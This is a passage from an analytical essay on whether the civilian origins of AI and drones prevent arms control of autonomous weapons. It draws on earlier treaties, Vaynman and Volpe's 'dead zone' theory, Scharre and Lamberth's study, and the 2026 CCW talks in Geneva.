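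Boutique systems, such as the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (drones that fly alongside crewed fighters), face the most obstacles, but many of these obstacles have little to do with civilian technology. The systems are expensive to develop and maintain, and only a sophisticated organisation can operate them.

Armed forces adopt a new weapon only if it offers enough of an advantage over what they have, so slow adoption does not always mean that a technology is difficult to turn into a weapon. RUSI points out that a drone swarm may be no more effective than an artillery barrage or a long-range missile. Armed groups have fewer alternatives, so they may adopt autonomous weapons sooner. RUSI based its assessment on a literature review and interviews with three experts, so its ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements.

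Ukraine's drones do not fit neatly into any of the classes. Many began as commercial products, but Ukraine has trained their software on classified data and its army uses them in great numbers. RUSI warns that even simple systems can cause problems for Western armed forces when an enemy has enough of them. An army that needs weapons urgently can therefore get around some of the obstacles Verbruggen describes by accepting less reliable weapons and using more of them.

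## Whether civilian origins and uses defeat arms control

Verbruggen concluded that effective governance is within reach, but states may fail to control even a weapon that is hard to build. Where a technology came from is a separate question from who uses it now. People who expect states to fail often argue from history in a way that confuses the two. They say arms control succeeded in the past because the weapons came out of military research, so governments could restrict them without disturbing civilian life. But a factory inspector needs to know what the factory makes today, and whether the military or a dye manufacturer funded the original invention hardly matters to her.

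### What earlier treaties restricted

| Weapon | Who led development | Civilian use | What the treaty restricts | How states check compliance | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Armed forces | Narrow, mainly electricity | Acquisition by states without the weapons | International inspections of civilian nuclear sites | Few states have the weapons, but those states keep them |
| Chemical | Civilian industry, then armed forces | Very wide | All development, possession and use | Declarations and inspections, including at civilian plants | Nearly all states have joined; some serious violations |
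| Blinding lasers | Armed forces | Very wide for lasers in general | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | No inspections | Good compliance so far |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Armed forces | Very wide for explosives, none for mines | Production, possession, transfer and use | Mostly states' reports on themselves | Steep fall in use, but major powers stayed out and some members have left |
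| Autonomous weapons | Both; civilians lead in the newer software | Very wide for software and drones | No treaty | No treaty | No treaty |

Nuclear weapons fit the historical claim best, since governments developed them in secret military programmes. Even so, civilian uses of the technology made control harder, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore leaves enrichment legal and relies on international inspectors to check that states use the material peacefully.

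Landmines fit less well, because many of the explosives that armies use began as products for construction and mining. The 1997 mine ban covers anti-personnel mines, which are easy to tell apart from quarry charges, and does not restrict explosives themselves. Sauer and Elvira Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, judged in 2020 that the treaty had almost ended the use of these mines and the trade in them. That now looks too favourable. Russia has laid mines widely in Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack, not because explosives have civilian uses.

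### The chemical counterexample

Chemical weapons are a direct counterexample to the claim that civilian origins and uses defeat arms control. They came from a civilian industry that by 1900 supplied most of the economy, and some of the gases that killed soldiers in the First World War, such as chlorine and phosgene, still have major industrial uses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with civilian uses by banning chemicals according to their purpose. It defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore buy chlorine, but chlorine is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to gas people with it. The definition also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The convention does list specific chemicals, but it uses the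 lists to determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Warfare agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, face the strictest rules.

Nobody can tell from outside a factory what it is for, so the negotiators needed inspections. Western governments insisted on them, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987. But inspections could expose trade secrets at thousands of civilian plants, and military secrets at sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The solution was "managed access", which lets inspectors enter a site but allows its owners to lock data in a safe and cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies helped write these procedures. They were already used to inspectors from their own governments, and their technology was by then old enough that a visitor would learn little of value to a competitor.

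The chemical case shows that wide civilian use does not rule out a ban, or even inspections. It was an easier case than AI in one respect, because armies confined chemical weapons to special units, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of the army. Civilian industry did not prevent a ban on biological weapons either, but the 1972 convention that bans them has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Diplomats later tried to add inspections and failed, partly because of strong opposition from biotechnology companies, which had far more secrets to protect than the chemical industry.

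### Detecting violations without revealing secrets

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe try to explain such differences in *Dual Use Deception*. They observe that almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states control some weapons and not others. They divide dual use into two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions follow different development paths, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones. Integration is how deeply a technology is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy, and it is high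 when the technology is cheap and has many uses.

A state that signs an arms control treaty wants to catch others cheating, and it has to inspect them more closely if military and civilian uses of the technology are hard to distinguish. But it must also let others inspect its own facilities, and if the technology is widely used, foreign inspectors may learn about weapons and products that the treaty does not cover. Inspectors checking that a factory makes no armed drones might also learn how it builds its best batteries and where to bomb it in a war. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the inspections needed to detect cheating would reveal more than states can accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

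They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some of these technologies changed over time, so the test covered 29 cases.

| Civilian and military versions | Integration | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Fewest obstacles | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Agreement possible with close inspection | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
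| Easy to tell apart | High | Agreement possible with little or no inspection | 16 | Warships, explosives, lasers |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Agreement very unlikely | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

Biotechnology was the only technology in the dead zone that states banned, and nobody can verify compliance with that convention. Only three of the six cases that called for close inspection led to agreements.

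The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved between categories. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans demanded inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from large, well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and the Americans dropped their demand in the talks that limited these missiles.

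By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Bad relations between the United States and the Soviet Union can't fully explain the failure, because the two governments signed a treaty on missiles in 1979, while the first round was making little progress.

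The theory is less good at predicting results. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology get the same scores in the dataset. Both have military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, low military integration and high civilian integration. To decide which integration score matters more, Vaynman and Volpe look at what armies and companies argued during the negotiations. That may be good history, but someone who knew only the scores could not have predicted which of the two treaties would have inspections.

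### Where autonomous weapons fit

Vaynman and Volpe do not score autonomous weapons. They place drones made since 2006 in the dead zone and expect attempts to control military AI to fail for the same reasons, since the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie in software that no state wants to show its rivals. This forecast goes beyond their evidence because they left technologies that merely improve other weapons out of the dataset, and they describe AI as one of these.

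Small autonomous drones probably belong in the dead zone, as the spread of adapted commercial drones in Ukraine suggests. But nobody would mistake a larger weapon such as the Harpy for a civilian product, so inspectors could count such weapons fairly easily. They would struggle to tell whether the software requires a person's approval before an attack, but they would have the same trouble if arms companies had written all of it. Much of the difficulty of verifying autonomous weapons therefore comes from software and has little to do with civilian origins.

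### Military value and clear rules

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a restriction and whether it can work in practice.

What states want depends mostly on how useful the weapon is, weighed against how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Nuclear weapons are worse than gas, but states have given up gas and kept nuclear weapons because they are so much more useful. States could give up blinding lasers without losing much, since the ban still lets them dazzle an enemy temporarily. To hold back, states also need to fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind. Syria's government used gas on its own people, who had no means of retaliating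 in kind.

Whether a restriction can work depends on how clear it is, whether armies can obey it in battle, whether states can see that others obey it, and how many states have to take part. Civilian technology mainly affects the last of these, because if many countries can make a weapon, as in Sauer's account of diffusion, many have to agree to restrict it. Civilian technology also makes the rule harder to word. "No AI" would be less clear than "no gas" and would resemble a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industry.

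States did try to restrict particular products of industry, with mixed results. Limits on submarine attacks and on the bombing of cities collapsed in the world wars because armies could not follow them without giving up too much military advantage. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, the limits did not collapse because civilians also had engines and aircraft. None of these bans needed limits on civilian use to succeed.

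Scharre and Lamberth are therefore more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe, although they consider a ban on all military AI impractical. They suggest, for example, that states worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not, because a weapon on a drone is easier to see than the drone's software. Inspecting the software would be a weak solution, since a government could install a different version after the inspectors left. A ban on small armed drones would be easier to check, but few armies seem likely to accept one since the war in Ukraine began.

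Rosert and Sauer emphasise another difference, which is that autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. The campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines each had a simple message about a particular injury. Blindness frightens everyone, and photographs of people who had lost legs changed how governments saw mines, which armies had long considered indispensable. Autonomous weapons are also hard to define, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and users can switch on or off. Campaigners had argued that such weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but better technology could weaken that objection. Rosert and Sauer advised them to argue instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and to ask for a duty to keep humans in control.

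### Regulating human control

That advice contains the most direct reply to the worry about dual use. A rule can set requirements for how people use force without restricting the technology. Engineers could go on developing image recognition and drones, and armies could buy them, as long as a person kept control over each attack. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes AI as "omni-use" and similarly recommends restricting behaviour and military uses.

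The idea has influenced the talks. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the negotiations, says one delegation at a meeting in early 2026 called for a ban on systems that do not allow meaningful human control. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

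This approach removes most of the threat to civilian industry, but it does not solve the problem of cheating. A state can say that an officer approved every strike, and its enemy has no way to check. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating behaviour when a technology falls in the dead zone, but they acknowledge that others can then respond only after the damage is done. The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections, but armies had little reason to break it.

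Similar rules also have a discouraging record. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans on a weapon usually lasted longer than rules that allowed it only in some circumstances, which tended to break down in wartime. A requirement for human control is a rule of this kind. It leaves an army with weapons that could attack without a person, and when jamming cuts the link to the operator, the army will be tempted to let them attack on their own. A total ban would be clearer, but states would have to define the weapon, and they have failed for years to agree on a definition.

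### The talks in Geneva

States in the CCW addressed early on the fear that arms control would hold back civilian innovation. One of the eleven guiding principles they endorsed in 2019 is that their discussions, and any resulting measures, should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology or access to them. The principles are not binding, but governments worried about civilian research could cite them as agreed text.

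The expert group then worked on the elements of a possible agreement. The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, according to the peace organisation WILPF. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them. The UN General Assembly had asked CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript.

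The Review Conference in November had to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Russia held up the opening day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). At the end, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

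This is slightly more than the expert group's old task of formulating elements of an instrument. The states could still turn the result into a binding protocol, but they have not agreed to do so. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions seem fair, though the campaigners have the better case if the aim was to have rules before the weapons are common.

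Dual use does not obviously explain this outcome. According to the campaign's figures in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 130 countries support a binding agreement and only about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia, oppose one. Supporters and opponents have to deal with the same civilian technology. The opponents named are advanced military powers, and ABC News reported that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing these weapons. However, many of the 130 countries are unlikely to build advanced autonomous weapons soon, so they would lose little under a ban. Their support therefore does not show that countries with large AI industries would be unharmed by one.

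Only some of the opponents' arguments have relied on dual use. In a working paper for the expert group's first session in 2017, Russia described the difficulty of separating civilian from military work on autonomous systems as an essential obstacle, and objected to restricting the benefits of the technology. The United States argued in a 2018 paper that autonomy could make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians, which is an argument for the weapons that does not depend on dual use. Russia's objection is less convincing because the 2019 principle promises to protect peaceful uses, and because supporters are asking for limits on killing without human control rather than on civilian technology.

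Dual use may still matter indirectly. A government has less reason to give up autonomous weapons if it thinks its rivals could secretly make them from civilian drones, and it would then oppose a treaty on military grounds. Outsiders can't separate this concern about dual use from the government's other military motives. But the government would have similar doubts about rivals' purely military weapons, because it can't see their software either.

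The consensus rule let about a dozen states stop the rest, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. CCW members banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995. The United States had opposed that ban but changed its mind after experts assembled by the Red Cross made the case against the weapons and negotiators narrowed the text to lasers designed to blind. Military opposition is therefore a more basic cause of the failure in 2026 than the consensus rule.

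Supporters could get around the consensus rule. Rosert and Sauer noted that consensus is only a tradition, which the convention does not require, and proposed that members vote. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as opponents of landmines did in 1996, when they set up talks that could decide by a two-thirds majority. They had a treaty within 14 months, but China, India, Russia and the United States did not join it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably lack the same countries, which include some of those most able to build the weapons. It might still discourage them, since the mine ban influenced some governments that never signed it, though it did not stop Russia from mining Ukraine.
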